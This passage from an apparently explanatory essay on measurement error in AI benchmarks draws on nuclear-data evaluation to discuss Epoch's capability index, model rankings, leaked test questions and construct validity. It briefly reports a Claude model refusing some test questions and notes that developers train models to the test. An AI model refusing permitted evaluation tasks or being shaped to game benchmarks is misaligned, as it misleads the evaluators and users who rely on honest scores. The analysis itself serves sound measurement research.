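Some of the uncertainty comes from choices inside the calculation. Epoch's noise distribution can't produce a score of exactly 100%, so the program replaces perfect scores with 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects to how much the index depends on this replacement value. On the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, for which Epoch publishes a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, a score of 99.9% taken alone implies a capability of about 178, while 99% implies about 167. The index combines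 many benchmarks, so the effect on a model's final number should be smaller. The effect is largest for the best models, which have the most scores near 100%.

The mix of benchmarks also affects how models rank. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, places GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall (166 to 164) but behind it on software engineering (164 to 167). Other evaluators disagree about the November pair, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places GPT-6.2 Astra second to Fable 5.2. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, place GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, although they find it weak at software engineering.

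These three results don't contradict one another, because each evaluator chose different tasks, but together they rule out a confident claim that either model is better in general. A claim that both are far ahead of GPT-5 is much safer, because they score 24 points above it on the index and an error of 4 or 5 points wouldn't change that conclusion.

### How the nuclear and AI cases differ

The cases differ mainly in what evaluators use to separate the errors:

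| Case | What separates the errors | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 cross section | Errors that vary smoothly with energy, and an anchor | A bias in every experiment |
| Peelle's puzzle | Knowing whether an error is fixed or proportional | Details the laboratories didn't report |
| Questions and runs | Repeated answers to each question | A benchmark unlike the questions it stands for |
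| Judge models | Several judges marking the same answers | A bias that all the judges share |
| Grader bias | Human labels | Mistakes in the labels |
| Harness and evaluator | The same models in several set-ups | A fault in every set-up |
| Time horizon | Expert checks at several task lengths | Errors that grow steadily with length |

AI evaluators have some advantages over nuclear physicists. They can repeat a test thousands of times at little cost and give two models exactly the same questions, whereas physicists can't rerun an experiment from 1971 with the same foil.

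The uranium-235 fission cross section at a given energy is the same in every laboratory, but a model's accuracy depends on which population of questions someone has in mind, and sometimes on what counts as the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Claude Fable 5 refused some test questions. Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when another Claude model answered those questions in its place, and dropped significantly when evaluators scored refusals as failures. More data wouldn't settle which ranking is right, because one is for Fable 5 with a substitute model and the other is for Fable 5 alone.

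Laboratories that build their own detectors are also more independent of each other than evaluators who share a grader model, answer key or harness. Epoch AI notes that developers can optimize for particular tests, which makes the index overestimate some models. There is some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, so the true gap between open and proprietary models may be larger than it looks.

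The nuclear method should carry over to benchmarks wherever evaluators can vary one source of error while holding the others fixed, and have a reference for checking errors that all the measurements share. Evaluators can easily vary questions and runs this way. For graders, they can meet both conditions if someone pays for careful human labels. For set-ups, they can meet the first only by testing every model in every harness, which leaderboards seldom do. Evaluators also have to decide beforehand what the score is for, since this determines which differences count as errors.

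Old results need to remain usable too. Schnabel and colleagues say that many past nuclear evaluations can no longer be reproduced, and they hope Bayesian networks will let evaluators update them with new measurements. A benchmark result also can't be reproduced if the evaluator publishes only a percentage and the developer later withdraws the model. If the evaluator also publishes the mark for every question and run, others can redo the estimate when someone finds a faulty grader.

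### Leaked questions

A benchmark's questions and answers can end up in a model's training data. Suppose B has memorized a tenth of the 500 questions and would otherwise score 72%. Its score rises to 0.9 × 72 + 0.1 × 100, or 74.8%. The extra 2.8 points are nearly as large as the corrected gap between A and B.

None of the four error terms would reveal this. The memorized answers are correct, so human checks confirm them. B gives them on every run, so its run-to-run error goes down. Memorization makes the score wrong only as an estimate of how B would do on questions it hasn't seen, not as a measure of how it does on these 500.

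Evaluators can check for leakage by testing both models on the old questions and on new ones written after training ended. If B's score drops more than A's on the new questions, leakage is a likely reason. Comparing the two drops allows for the possibility that the new questions are harder. But with 500 questions in each set and five runs, this comparison has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so it would often miss a leak worth 2.8 points. For an 80% chance of detecting a leak that size, evaluators would need about 1,700 questions in each set.

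Keeping questions secret avoids the problem but makes testing harder. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's data retention rules would have exposed the foundation's private test set, so the public had no verified score for the model.

### Errors the data can't separate

The split between sources may not be identifiable, meaning that several different splits fit the data equally well. In the invented example, the scores determine the sum of A's accuracy and its set-up error to within 2.5 points, but not how much of that sum comes from each.

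A joint model lets readers see which errors the data gave no information about, because the posterior for such an error is the same as its prior. Evaluators should therefore publish both. The covariances also let readers correct an estimate without repeating the test. For example, A's accuracy and its set-up error have a posterior correlation of about −0.8. If someone later shows that this harness favors A by 3 points, readers can lower A's estimated accuracy by 3 points, and its standard error falls from 4.3 to about 2.5.

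The estimated split between error sources can look precise merely because of an assumption nobody checked. Examples are the smoothness condition in the uranium example and the assumption that a grader treats two models alike. Evaluators can check for this by changing one assumption at a time, as in the table of priors above. If the split changes a lot but the total hardly changes, they should report only the total as a finding.

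### Benchmarks that measure the wrong thing

All of these errors are differences between a score and the accuracy it is meant to estimate. Even a perfect estimate of that accuracy may be weak evidence of the ability people care about. A test has construct validity, a term from psychology, if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure.

The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) summarizes a review in which 42 researchers examined 445 benchmarks. About half of the benchmarks were meant to test abstract qualities, such as reasoning or harmlessness, that their makers hadn't clearly defined. Without a clear definition, nobody can say which population of questions the benchmark should represent, so neither generalized accuracy nor its question-sampling error has a clear meaning.

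Some validity problems can be treated as ordinary error terms. In one of the institute's examples, a test asks for the answer to a simple logic puzzle in a complicated format, so a model that solves the puzzle but gets the format wrong looks worse at logic than it is. Evaluators can give the same puzzles in several formats and estimate the effect of the format. Following the review's advice to define a concept precisely and control for unrelated factors would let them treat more validity problems this way.

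Some error sources can't be estimated from benchmark scores. A model that does well on multiple-choice medical exams may still lack most of what a doctor needs, because exams cover only a small part of the job. An evaluator could add a term for this to the joint model, but no exam result would inform it, so its posterior would be the same as its prior. A wide prior would at least discourage overconfident claims, but testing the model on the work itself would be more useful.

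Epoch has tested models on its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on these tasks. In November, Hong tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) lists several reasons why benchmark scores and performance on real work diverge, including that benchmarks favor tasks that are easy to grade and that developers sometimes train models to the test.

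The same approach could test the index. If evaluators had both index values and work scores for ten or more models, they could estimate how well the index predicts work scores and how large the typical error is. That estimate would apply only to work like Epoch's, and evaluators would need to update it regularly, because developers can train for the index without making their models better at the job.
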